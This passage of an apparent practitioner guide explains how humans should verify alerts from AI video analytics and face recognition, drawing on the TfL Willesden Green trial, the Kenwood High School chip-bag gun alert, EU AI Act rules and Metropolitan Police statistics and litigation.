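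The second reviewer should not know the first one's answer. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, people were more likely to accept a false match when another person had supposedly called it "same". *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* lists knowledge of a colleague's decision as a possible source of bias for super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces whom some police forces employ. The paper reports no known earlier research on how such information affects these experts, so the case for blind review of faces rests mainly on studies of volunteers and evidence from other forensic fields.

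An agency can easily undermine blind review by accident. To save time, it may send the second reviewer only the matches that the first one approved. The second reviewer then knows that the first approved every match they receive. Including some rejected matches prevents this, though it adds a few checks.

Howard and colleagues summarise a study in which pairs who talked to each other matched faces better than individuals, though the pair did no better than its stronger member or fell short of what two independent people should achieve. It makes sense for each reviewer to write down an answer before they talk. RATP's operators looked at doubtful alerts together, which is quicker but lets the more confident person decide.

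The time a second review takes depends on the number of alerts. Checking every alert a second time would have added about 14 minutes a day at SNCF. At the Cannes film festival, it would have taken a second person working round the clock. An agency with that many alerts should fix the software's settings before it hires anyone, and can keep double review for cases that might end in a stop, a fine or an arrest.

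### Specialists, hidden information and test alerts

Trained examiners are the best choice for a face search that can wait. The 21-point advantage that White and colleagues found is large, but with only seven examiners, the true average could plausibly be from about 53 to 85 percent. The examiners also overlooked the applicant's photograph as often as the other groups did. They are expensive, and few agencies could keep one available all night for live alerts. A patrol officer is already there and can speak to the person, but usually has only seconds to compare the faces and may feel pressure to act on the control room's alert.

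An agency with more time can use *sequential unmasking*, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information. The examiner first describes the face in the camera image, then sees the candidates, and learns other facts about the case only after recording a judgement. The agency can also remove the scores and shuffle the candidates. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled lists of fingerprints that software had ranked. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

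Shuffling the candidates takes more time because the examiner can no longer start with the most likely one, and someone else, or the software, has to withhold the case details. The faces can still be shown together. In the Italian test, people answered correctly 67 percent of the time when they saw a grid of faces and 57 percent when they saw one face per screen.

White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists to measure errors at work. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. In a control room, an agency could insert recorded incidents and known false alerts. This would show how often staff recognize each kind, and staff would see the rarer kind more often. Two test alerts a day add up to 60 a month, which is enough for a rough figure for the whole room. With ten operators, that is only six each, too few to judge anyone individually.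 The system must reveal the test as soon as the operator answers, before anyone sends a team or stops a train.

A limit on alerts per hour leaves reviewers time for each check. At 30 seconds each, 120 alerts would fill an hour, and nobody can keep that up through a shift. In a study by Hua and colleagues, people viewed faces for 2 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, and then saw the system's answer. They changed their answers more often after the 2-second views. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer lowered their accuracy by 44 percent after 2-second views and by 31 percent after 10-second views, but there were too few such cases to be sure of the difference.

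If the software silently drops alerts above the limit, operators will miss events. It is safer to bring in another operator when alerts reach the limit and have a supervisor look for the camera or setting causing the excess. The supervisor can then switch off one bad rule and keep the others running.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an agency will not be allowed to act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The rule covers live face recognition and searches of recorded images, but not number plate recognition, incident alerts that identify nobody, or passport gates that only check whether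 travellers are who they claim to be.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption has to come from the law, so a police force can't grant itself one because it is short of staff. A transit company that uses face recognition for any other purpose can't rely on the exemption.

The article requires the two people to verify the match "separately" but doesn't require the second to be unaware of the first one's answer. Under the Act's preamble, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. An agency could therefore argue that it complies when a colleague clicks "confirm" under the first reviewer's name. The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that such a click would add little protection.

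The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed it this year, and the obligations for this category of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator. Public authorities may have longer for systems they already use. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the proposal, gives a date of 2 August 2030. An agency that counts on the 2030 date should check it against the final text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows with the changes marked.

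## Reviewing an incident or weapon alert as it happens

A full check takes minutes, and some alerts need a response sooner. A train at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so if an operator spends ten seconds studying a dark shape on the track, the train comes 140 metres closer. An alert about an unattended bag usually allows more time, because the bag will still be there a minute later.

The right amount of checking also depends on the response. Holding a train for a minute does little harm if the shape turns out to be a shadow, so the operator can hold the train first and check afterwards. Armed officers may point guns at someone before they discover that an alert was false, so the operator should look at the picture, even if only for a few seconds, before requesting armed officers.

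### The first minute

The operator should open the live view first, because the image in the alert is already old. The live view shows whether anyone is in danger now and where the person has gone. An operator needs to know at once that an alert is about the track, but for less urgent alerts it is better to watch the footage before reading the software's label.

Next, the operator should replay the ten or fifteen seconds before the alert. In a single frame, a dark object sticking out of a fist could be a gun, a phone or an umbrella handle. The recording may show the person taking it out of a pocket and putting it to their ear.

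The operator should also check the second camera, if there is one. If it shows no gun or bag, the operator should make sure it has a clear view of the spot before dismissing the alert.

The operator should then compare the picture with the rule that raised the alert. An alert for "presence in a forbidden zone" is correct if a train driver walks through a staff gate, but no one needs to respond. If the rule was "arms raised", the operator should look for signs of a fight, because the software hasn't checked for one.

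Staff nearby can often confirm or rule out an alert by radio. The question "What is the man by the stairs holding?" is better than "Has he got a gun?", because people tend to lean towards an answer they have just heard. If the alert is about a weapon, staff should answer from where they are, without approaching the person.

| Alert | Before checking | Most useful quick check | If still unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
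| Person on the track | Stop or hold trains | Live picture, then a second camera | Keep trains stopped until staff have looked |
| Possible gun | Keep the person in view and call a second reviewer | The seconds before the alert, then a second camera | Tell the police about an unconfirmed object and keep them updated |
| Unattended bag | Nothing | Replay to see who left it | Follow the agency's procedure for suspect items |
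| Person on the floor | Nothing | Live picture | Send someone to help |
| Raised arms | Nothing | Live picture | Radio the nearest colleague |
| Long stay on a bench | Nothing | Live picture | Send a member of staff to talk to the person |

If the operator passes the alert on, a good message would be: "Platform 2, 17:42. The software flagged a possible gun. I can see a dark object in a man's right hand, about as long as the hand. Unconfirmed, and I'm looking for another angle." An officer who hears this knows to watch the man's hands, but also knows that he may be holding a phone. Hearing only "man with a gun on platform 2" would give the officer no reason to consider that he might not be armed.

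The operator should include the time in the message so the officer knows how old the information is. The operator should also say who will send the next update, and then send one even if nothing has changed.

### Separate people for watching and deciding

The Paris metro is a useful model for dividing this work, because RATP's operators only checked alerts, and the control post decided whether to send a team. During the Olympics, the software raised 2,085 alerts, and the operators forwarded 14 of them to the control post, or about one in 150.

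Staff who hear about so few alerts are more likely to take each one seriously. They also know what else is happening on the network and which teams are free. When two operators check a doubtful alert together, as RATP's did, they can save time by having one follow the live picture while the other replays the recording.

An agency that copies this arrangement should make sure its operators can switch quickly to another camera, as SNCF's could. Staff at the control post should also look at the picture before sending anyone, so that their decision doesn't depend entirely on the operator's description. Someone should regularly review a sample of the alerts that operators dismissed, because the control post never hears about a real incident that an operator mistakes for a false alert.

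When a person is on the track, two handovers take too long. The operator should be able to directly contact whoever can stop the trains, and tell the control post afterwards.

### The Willesden Green trial

At a small station, one supervisor may have to watch the alerts, decide what to do and carry it out. Transport for London (TfL) tested this arrangement at Willesden Green, a Jubilee line station, from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. It wanted a station with many passengers and few staff. According to TfL, it also wanted to avoid the engineering problems Network Rail had when it tried similar technology at a large station in central London.

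The software used the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. TfL began with 77 possible uses and chose 11, ranging from detecting people on the track to detecting litter. Some only produced statistics, while others sent live alerts to the station supervisors. The supervisors already had several programs to watch on a single office screen, so TfL mounted an iPad beside it that showed only the alerts.

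TfL agreed with the trade unions that supervisors could choose whether to use the system, and promised not to use it to measure their performance or discipline them. Twenty-five supervisors and managers tried it.

After looking at an alert, a supervisor could press one of three buttons:

- "Valid (Action Required)" meant that the software had detected the right thing and the supervisor needed to act.
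- "Valid (No Action Required)" meant that the detection was correct but nobody needed to do anything, for example because the person behind the barrier was a member of staff.
- "Invalid" meant that the software had made a mistake.

This is a good design because it separates the software's mistakes from correct alerts that nobody needed, and takes only one click. But it lacks a "can't tell" button, so a supervisor who was unsure had to guess or leave the alert unanswered.

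| Alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Unauthorised access | just over 7,000 |
| Standing over the yellow line for 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench for ten minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area | 433 |
| Stranded customers | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Arms raised | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
| Leaning over the platform edge | 39 |
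| Loitering in the ticket hall | 20 |
| Weapons | 6 |
| Smoking and vaping | 4 |

These numbers include events that staff acted out to train or test the software, so they don't show how often each kind of event really happened.

#### Correct alerts that annoyed the staff

Many complaints were about alerts that were technically correct. The software detected litter very accurately, but the supervisors didn't want a message about every abandoned newspaper and paper cup, so TfL switched that alert off. The software also raised an alert whenever a driver walked through one of the platform-end gates after a train had terminated. TfL hadn't realised how often trains terminated there, and removed that gate from the system. Night staff, who knew who was in the station, asked TfL to switch off everything except the track alert outside operating hours.

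By contrast, the software made mistakes in its alerts for unfolded bikes and e-scooters. For example, it couldn't tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter. TfL switched these alerts off too, after several months.

TfL used the raised-arms alert as a substitute for detecting aggression. It had no reports of violence against staff at the station during the trial, so the 66 alerts presumably came from simulations and from people raising their arms for harmless reasons. The alert for a person on the floor was more useful. It detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help, as well as people sitting with their legs over the platform edge. It also flagged rough sleepers and people begging at the entrances. TfL describes this as a chance to offer them care, but it could also lead staff to move them on.

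#### Parents and children at the ticket gates

The software correctly detected when two people went through a ticket gate together, but many of these pairs were parents with children. Alerts rose sharply when children were travelling to and from school. TfL's project team marked the parent-and-child alerts "Invalid" and had the software ignore anyone shorter than the gate. This is a sensible fix, although a tall child could still make a parent look like a fare evader.

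Station staff did not receive the fare evasion alerts, because TfL and the unions feared that confronting passengers could lead to violence. TfL had planned for its revenue staff to review them instead. But there were more than 300 alerts on some days, and TfL considered the detections very accurate, so it had the system mark them as acknowledged automatically. Staff therefore probably did not review most of the alerts individually.

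TfL extended the trial by six months to see whether the software could help catch repeat fare evaders, and stopped blurring the faces in these images. A member of staff had to see someone evade a fare and report it before a case could start; an alert alone was not enough. A revenue inspector then looked for a matching alert and sent the images to the member of staff, who confirmed whether they showed the same person. Any prosecution would rest on the staff member's statement.

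With this procedure, a case has a witness who saw the offence without being prompted by the software. But a witness who receives pictures of only one person may be too ready to identify that person as the offender. The procedure got little use because staff sent in only a handful of reports, too few for TfL to build a case against anyone.

#### Why the trial doesn't show how accurate the software was

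The system generated more than 44,000 alerts. It acknowledged about 25,000 of them automatically and sent the other 19,000 or so to supervisors, an average of 55 a day. Staff acknowledged just over 60 percent of the alerts they received.

According to TfL's slides, staff marked only 1 percent of the alerts as "Invalid", but this doesn't show that the other 99 percent were correct. One percent is between about 110 and 190 alerts, depending on whether TfL counted all the alerts it sent to staff or only those they acknowledged. Yet there were 644 bike and scooter alerts, and TfL switched them off because so many were false. Some supervisors probably ignored false alerts or pressed one of the other buttons. The alerts also included simulations, which should be easier to detect than ordinary incidents.

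The response to the safeguarding alerts is more worrying, since some of these are meant to help prevent suicides. They covered long stays on benches, loitering, and passengers too close to the platform edge. Staff acknowledged only 36 percent, leaving nearly 3,000 unacknowledged, though some supervisors may have responded without pressing a button. TfL says more than 300 alerts led to an extra announcement asking passengers to stand back from the yellow line.

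TfL found that some supervisors rarely worked at the station and had forgotten their login details, and that a small group didn't want to use the system. Lack of time doesn't explain the unanswered alerts, since 55 alerts a day at 30 seconds each take less than half an hour.

Others acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average response time. TfL dealt with this by having the system acknowledge any alert left unanswered for an hour. That lowers the average without making anyone respond faster. It would be better to pass an unanswered alert to another person after a minute or two and record that the first person hadn't replied.

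Supervisors also couldn't assume that no alerts meant no incidents. Early in the trial, a processor failed and some of the planned alerts didn't appear for several days. The whole system also went offline once because the SIM card in its router ran out of data. TfL then created reports that showed whether each camera was working. Operators need the same information on the alert screen so they can tell when a lack of alerts is due to a lost connection.

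TfL concluded that supervisors should be required to use the system if it spreads to more stations, so that someone answers every alert. This makes sense for the track and safeguarding alerts. But TfL should first remove the alerts that staff don't need, as it did with litter, or supervisors will learn to press a button without looking at the alert.

### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

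At Willesden Green, many alerts got no response. In Baltimore County, Maryland, police responded to an alert that reviewers had already cancelled.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting by the picnic tables outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a bag of chips. The school's cameras ran Omnilert's gun detection software, which flagged him.

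Under the school system's procedure, trained staff in its safety department review each alert and validate or cancel it, and only they notify the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes", according to the school system's joint statement with the police, printed in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*.

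Baltimore County Public Schools' *Commitment to School Safety* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The school's principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours are over, so the officer calls the local precinct. |
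| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. The reviewers had correctly decided 17 minutes earlier that there was no gun.

#### Why the cancellation didn't stop the police

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found in a November 2025 report that fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to the Baltimore Banner. The principal got it as a text message, opened the linked video, and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The inspectors noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text message that cancelled the alert.

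The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds. A safety line that somebody always answers might have prevented the stop. Showing "cancelled" across the picture on the video page might also have prevented it, because the principal was looking at that page at the time.

The call to the school resource officer started a new report outside the Omnilert system, and nothing connected it to the cancelled alert. Someone from the police department had helped to cancel the alert, but the precinct sent officers anyway. The description had also become more definite, changing from an image that might show a gun to a person with a weapon.

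A cancellation therefore has to reach everyone who received the alert, and anyone they have told. An agency can make this more likely in several ways:

- The cancellation replaces the alert on every screen, instead of arriving as a second message.
- Anyone who wants to pass on an alert checks its current status first.
- Whoever takes the call at the police asks where the report came from and who has confirmed it.
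- If officers are already on their way, the reviewer speaks to the dispatcher and waits until the dispatcher confirms that the officers have the message.

The last point matters because, according to the inspectors' report, the school system loses control of the notifications once the police are involved.

The inspectors recommended that the school system reconsider how many people get alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train school leaders and police twice a year. Switching to the app is probably the most valuable change, if the app shows clearly when someone has cancelled an alert. Sending alerts to fewer people would also help. A principal who isn't supposed to decide anything could receive only the alerts that safety staff have validated, but would then hear about a real gun a minute or two later.

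Training was also weak. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because there were no attendance records. The school system has since retrained its administrators and reminded its resource officers what to do after hours.

It is still unclear what the software reacted to. A company spokesperson said the light on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspectors instead blamed the position and angle of the student's hand. A reviewer can reject such an alert without knowing the cause, but the company needs to know it to fix the software.

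As of November 2026, the four students were suing the school system, the police and Omnilert, according to Bureau of AI's blog post *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. They allege that officers handcuffed and searched them without saying what they were suspected of.

### When the reviewer or the software gets a weapon wrong

The reviewers were right at Kenwood, but Jacobs concludes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the human check seems to have failed at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school uses software from ZeroEyes, whose analysts look at each possible gun before the company notifies the school or the police. The school went into lockdown and police responded after an alert about a student who was carrying a clarinet.

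The principal told parents that there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the image was harder to judge than the headline implies, but footage from the seconds before the alert or from a second camera might still have shown that the object was a clarinet. Analysts in a distant monitoring centre also can't ask a teacher in the corridor, whereas a station's own control room can check with staff on site.

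A system can also fail to alert when there is a gun, as happened at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025. A 17-year-old student fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds, killed another student and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert software was running at the time. A company representative told Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) that the student hadn't shown the gun in view of any camera on which gun detection was active. The company now recommends switching it on for every suitable camera.

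The software can detect a gun only in plain sight, not in a bag or under a coat. If a passenger calls to say that someone has a gun, the operator should never treat the lack of an alert as a reason to doubt the caller.

Transit agencies have published very little about how well gun detection works for them. At Willesden Green, a trained police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete around the station outside operating hours. TfL had no reports of real weapons during the trial, and the six alerts probably all came from these tests. TfL was pleased with the results, given the quality of the cameras, but it doesn't say how many times the officer displayed a weapon, so nobody can calculate recall.

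An agency that wants better evidence can repeat TfL's test and record every attempt. The test should also include phones, umbrellas and bags of chips, held in the same ways as the gun, because testing only with weapons measures missed detections but not false alarms.

### The case for acting early

Companies that sell gun detection argue that a faster response saves lives. ZeroEyes (2026) says that its analysts can check an image and alert the police and the school as quickly as 3 to 5 seconds after the software detects a gun. It gives the example of a school on more than 20 acres, where cameras could spot an armed person approaching on foot. Omnilert's system, which Baltimore County bought, can also lock doors automatically, according to Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023).

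The agencies make a similar case. GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the county's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the use of the software after the Kenwood incident. School officials said that it had worked as intended. The state's inspector general for education, Richard Henry, said in a radio interview that "this system works 100% of the time". Omnilert's *Experts Share the Value of AI Security Technology* quotes him and adds that reviewers immediately dismissed about 96 percent of alerts.

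Both statements can be true only if "works" means that the software flags possible guns for people to check. Omnilert says that the dismissed alerts included police officers, cadets and props for school plays, so some of them showed real guns or realistic copies, and the 96 percent isn't purely an error rate. Even so, a figure that high means that an alert on its own is a poor reason to send armed officers.

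There is some evidence that these systems detect real guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one school district's system identified six. ZeroEyes (2026) claims thousands of accurate detections across its customers but doesn't publish the number of false alerts alongside them. Undark found little or no evidence that such software has prevented a school shooting, though it may have, since prevented shootings are hard to count.

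How much a fast alert helps depends on when the gun becomes visible. If someone carries a rifle across a car park, a camera may record it a minute before the first shot, and staff can lock the doors. In Nashville, the shooting took 17 seconds. Even if a camera had recorded the gun at the first shot and the alert had gone out five seconds later, only 12 seconds of the shooting would have remained.

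The review takes less time than people who argue for speed suggest. At Kenwood it took about two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. If officers start driving while the reviewers are still checking, the review doesn't delay them, and about four minutes remain to turn them back, although there is a danger that the message won't reach them.

Sending a car for every alert wouldn't work, though. If reviewers dismiss 96 percent of alerts, officers would set out for 24 alerts that are later dismissed for every one that isn't. It is better for an operator to spend a few seconds filtering out the obvious mistakes first, and to send officers only if the object still looks like a gun. The operator should tell them that the alert is unconfirmed and that a second reviewer is checking it. An officer already in the station could arrive before the reviewers finish,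 and should watch from a safe distance until they do, unless the person threatens someone.

Other precautions can start even earlier. If a camera shows a possible gun on a platform, a controller can have the next train skip the station. If the object turns out to be an umbrella, some passengers have to travel back one station. Automatic locks should be used more cautiously in a station than in a school, because a closed gate can trap a crowd with the attacker, or cause a crush if people run towards it.

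An agency should decide in advance which of these steps an operator can take alone. An operator who needs permission to stop a train may stop it ten seconds too late, but if the operator can summon armed police alone, nobody else can catch a mistake before the call goes out.

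## Reviewing a live face recognition alert

A live face recognition alert means someone walking past a camera looks like a person on a police watchlist. The officer who receives it has to find out whether this is the person on the list, and whether the police still have a reason to stop them. The software only compares faces, so the alert doesn't show whether that reason still applies.

### How the software compares two faces

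The software first finds each face in the picture. It then locates points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and rotates and resizes the picture until those points sit in standard positions. This alignment makes a tilted head comparable with a straight one, but it can't restore the half of a face that is turned away from the camera.

Next, a neural network turns the aligned face into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. The developer trained the network to produce similar vectors from photographs of the same person and different vectors from photographs of different people. The individual numbers don't stand for features such as the width of the nose, so an officer can't learn from them what two faces have in common. Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the force's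 policy, that the Metropolitan Police calls the vector a biometric template.

Before a deployment, the software computes a vector for every watchlist photograph. It then compares each passer-by with the whole list and gives each comparison a similarity score. One common method is to multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the passer-by's was (0.8, 0.6). The score against a watchlist face at (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the score against a face at (0, 1) would be 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would raise an alert for the first face but not the second.

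The Met's threshold has been 0.64 on its supplier's scale since July 2024. If nobody on the list scores above the threshold, the system deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs the face on the operator's screen.

### Why a longer watchlist raises more false alerts

Each face added to the watchlist increases the chance that an innocent passer-by will trigger a false alert. If q is the chance that two different people's faces score above the threshold when compared, and the list has W faces, the chance of a false alert for one passer-by is 1 − (1 − q)^W. When q is tiny, this is almost exactly W × q. With N passers-by, the expected number of false alerts is about N × W × q, so doubling either the crowd or the list doubles that number.

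The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the Met's software fits this formula. At a threshold of 0.6, about 1 passer-by in 60,000 triggered a false alert with a list of 1,000 faces, and about 1 in 6,000 did with a list of 10,000. Both results give a q of about 1 in 60 million.

The Met's real lists are longer. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the British equality regulator, analysed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, in which the average list had 15,537 faces. The cameras scanned 1.7 million people. At the rate in the laboratory's test, those deployments would have produced about 440 false alerts, but the force counted no more than 12.

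The higher threshold is probably the main reason. But from January to early September 2024, when the threshold was mostly still 0.6, the Met counted only one false alert per 33,435 faces. That is also far fewer than the test suggests for a list of that length. The Met's lists may have been shorter then. Some false alerts may also have gone uncounted, because an alert is counted as false only if somebody discovers the mistake.

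According to the same analysis, the police identified an average of 0.06 percent of the people on the list at each deployment, or about nine out of 15,537. The other names could only add false alerts, so a force should leave out people who are unlikely to be in the area.

The Met's policy requires each watchlist to suit the purpose of the deployment. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reports that staff create the list less than 24 hours before the deployment. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues question how closely the lists fit each place, noting that two were exactly the same length. The High Court judges did not find this easy to put down to coincidence, but they drew no conclusion.

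### From the alert to the conversation

At a Met deployment, specially trained engagement officers compare the images and decide whether the match is plausible. Under the policy, they should consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused the alert. An alert must not automatically lead to a stop, but officers are generally expected to speak to the person after this check.

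The British Transport Police describe a different check at stations, in which an officer compares the camera image with the passenger, then decides whether to speak to them. This comparison confirms that the officer has found the right passenger in the crowd, but it doesn't test the software's conclusion unless the officer also looks at the watchlist photograph.

Before approaching, the officer should compare the person with the watchlist image, starting with features that change slowly, such as the shape of the ears, scars and moles. Hair, beards and glasses are poor evidence for or against a match. A clear difference in the ears is a good reason to let the person walk on.

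The quality and age of the watchlist photograph also matter. The Met's list consists mainly of custody photographs because CCTV stills are not accurate enough, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). A custody photograph is usually sharp, but it may be years old. If it is old, the officer should expect some differences even when the match is correct, and rely less on the comparison.

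The officer also needs to read why the person is on the list. A listed person may be wanted on an arrest warrant, but may also be subject to a court order with conditions, missing, or the victim of a serious crime. Reuters watched officers in Victoria briefly question a man after an alert and let him go. The police later said the alert was about court-imposed restrictions, not a warrant.

An officer could open with "A camera picked you out as looking like someone we want to speak to. It can be wrong. Could you tell me your name?" This is better than asking "Are you Daniel Reed?", which gives away the name the officer is trying to check and, if the match is wrong, tells a stranger who the police are looking for. The British Transport Police say they always explain why they have chosen to speak to someone, and hand over a leaflet with contact details.

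The officer then has to establish identity without relying on the face match, for example from a name and date of birth, a document or a tattoo listed in the police record. If the details don't fit the entry, the officer should say so, let the person go and log a false alert. Q Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports that officers did roughly this after the only false alert in the Met's Croydon trial, speaking to the person and then allowing them to leave.

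### What an alert permits in law

England and Wales have no statute specifically about police face recognition. Officers use their general powers, and each force writes its own policy. Under the Met's policy, an alert should not count as "sufficient grounds by itself for arrest, search or detention", and officers should make further enquiries first. The policy makes an exception for someone who doesn't cooperate. If an officer honestly believes that an arrest or detention can't wait, the checks must follow as soon as reasonably practicable.

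The words "by itself" do not specify how much the officer has to add. An officer who argues that the alert and their own view of the two faces are together enough is relying on the same resemblance twice. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, makes this point about human review in general.

If the person declines to answer, the officer has learned nothing new about their identity. Avoiding the camera shouldn't count against anyone either, because the British Transport Police offer another route to passengers who don't want to pass it.

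Western Australia's policy is slightly broader than the Met's. Under the policy, according to Eurasia Review, a live alert alone is not grounds for an arrest or for using any police power.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for specified purposes, and then only under conditions and oversight. Even where its use is allowed, police may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output. The Act's separate requirement for two people to verify a match will apply later.

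British law on police face recognition may soon change. The government announced in May 2026 that it would add a legal framework, with an independent regulator, to its Police Reform Bill. The Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy remains in effect while the force reviews it, according to guidance on its website.

### Shaun Thompson's stop and his court case

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson was leaving London Bridge station after a shift with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from knife crime. Police pulled him aside and told him he was a "wanted man", according to *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026). When he asked why, they said they were there to find out.

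The police were questioning Thompson because the software had matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm and had breached his bail.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list but kept questioning him and made him prove his identity. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The stop lasted about 30 minutes. According to the judgment, it ended after officers looked at the police record on his brother, and a passport photograph on Thompson's phone confirmed who he was. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment*, Thompson says that his bank cards and passport weren't enough to convince them. Both accounts can be true if the officers didn't accept the documents at first.

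The police record could have helped sooner, because it was available from the moment of the alert, and reading it is much less intrusive than taking fingerprints. With relatives, the officer has to choose carefully which details to compare. Brothers can share a surname and an address, so a match on those would seem to confirm the mistake, but a first name and a date of birth would usually reveal it. A higher threshold might not have prevented the alert, because the system had rated the brothers as highly similar.

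Thompson sued together with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. He withdrew his claim about the stop under an agreement that included a payment to him, so the court never ruled on it. The Met had meanwhile replaced the policy in force when he was stopped, and he and Carlo challenged the new one.

Thompson and Carlo argued that the Metropolitan Police's rules gave officers too much freedom to choose where to place the cameras. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its policies did not sufficiently limit whom it could put on a watchlist and where it could use the system. Martin Utley, an expert for Thompson and Carlo, estimated that the Met's rules would allow cameras in 85 percent of its territory. The judges refused to admit his reports because the legal question was whether the rules limit officers' choices, not how much of the territory is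 open to cameras.

The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) attributes this mainly to the combined effect of the policy's limits on why, where and for whom the police may use the cameras. The claimants had not asked the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate, and the judges said the merits of the technology were not their concern. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the street checks work. Thompson said he would appeal.

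### Results in London

The periods in this table overlap, and a dash means that the sources give no figure.

| Force and period | Threshold | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.6, then 0.62 and 0.64 | – | – | 2.1% of alerts | – |
| Met, 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | – | 453 | 0 | – |
| Met, 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | – | – | 12 | – |
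| Met, year to September 2025 | 0.64 | over 3 million | – | 10 | 962 |
| Met, Croydon fixed cameras | – | over 470,000 | – | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | – | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By the Met's figures, at most about 1 percent of alerts that year were false, assuming each of the 962 arrests followed at least one correct alert.

The 12 false alerts of 2025 give a rough idea of how well the officers' first look works. Four led to no contact with the person, so officers presumably approached the other eight. The visual check stopped at most a third of these mistakes, and possibly fewer, because officers may have lost sight of some of the four. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from the conversation, which required a police stop.

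Eight of the 10 people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC. The Met calls the imbalance statistically insignificant, but its significance depends heavily on what share of passers-by were Black. If the share was a quarter and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, a group of 10 would include eight or more Black people about once in 2,400 times. A watchlist with a large share of Black faces could also produce the imbalance.

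Arrest totals for 2025 vary. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reports that the Met's lawyers told the court 231 deployments had led to 801 arrests specifically because of face recognition. Biometric Update gives a police figure of more than 1,100. The larger number may include arrests for something officers found during a stop, such as a knife.

The railway trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, but no alert led to an arrest. The British Transport Police say they use the setting the National Physical Laboratory recommended, but their public description of the trial does not state its value. In the 130 Met deployments, police identified roughly one person on the list for every 1,400 faces. At that rate, police would have made about 350 identifications among half a million passengers.

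One explanation is that the railway list is shorter, since Transport for London (2026) says it focuses on serious offences such as robbery and sexual assault. The system may also have missed people. In August the force extended the trial to Underground stations, where it was due to run until November.

### A correct match with a wrong entry

Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live face recognition for the Met and nationally, told Reuters that no arrest has ever followed a false alert. The case of McMahon, a 59-year-old roofer, shows why the definition of a false alert matters.

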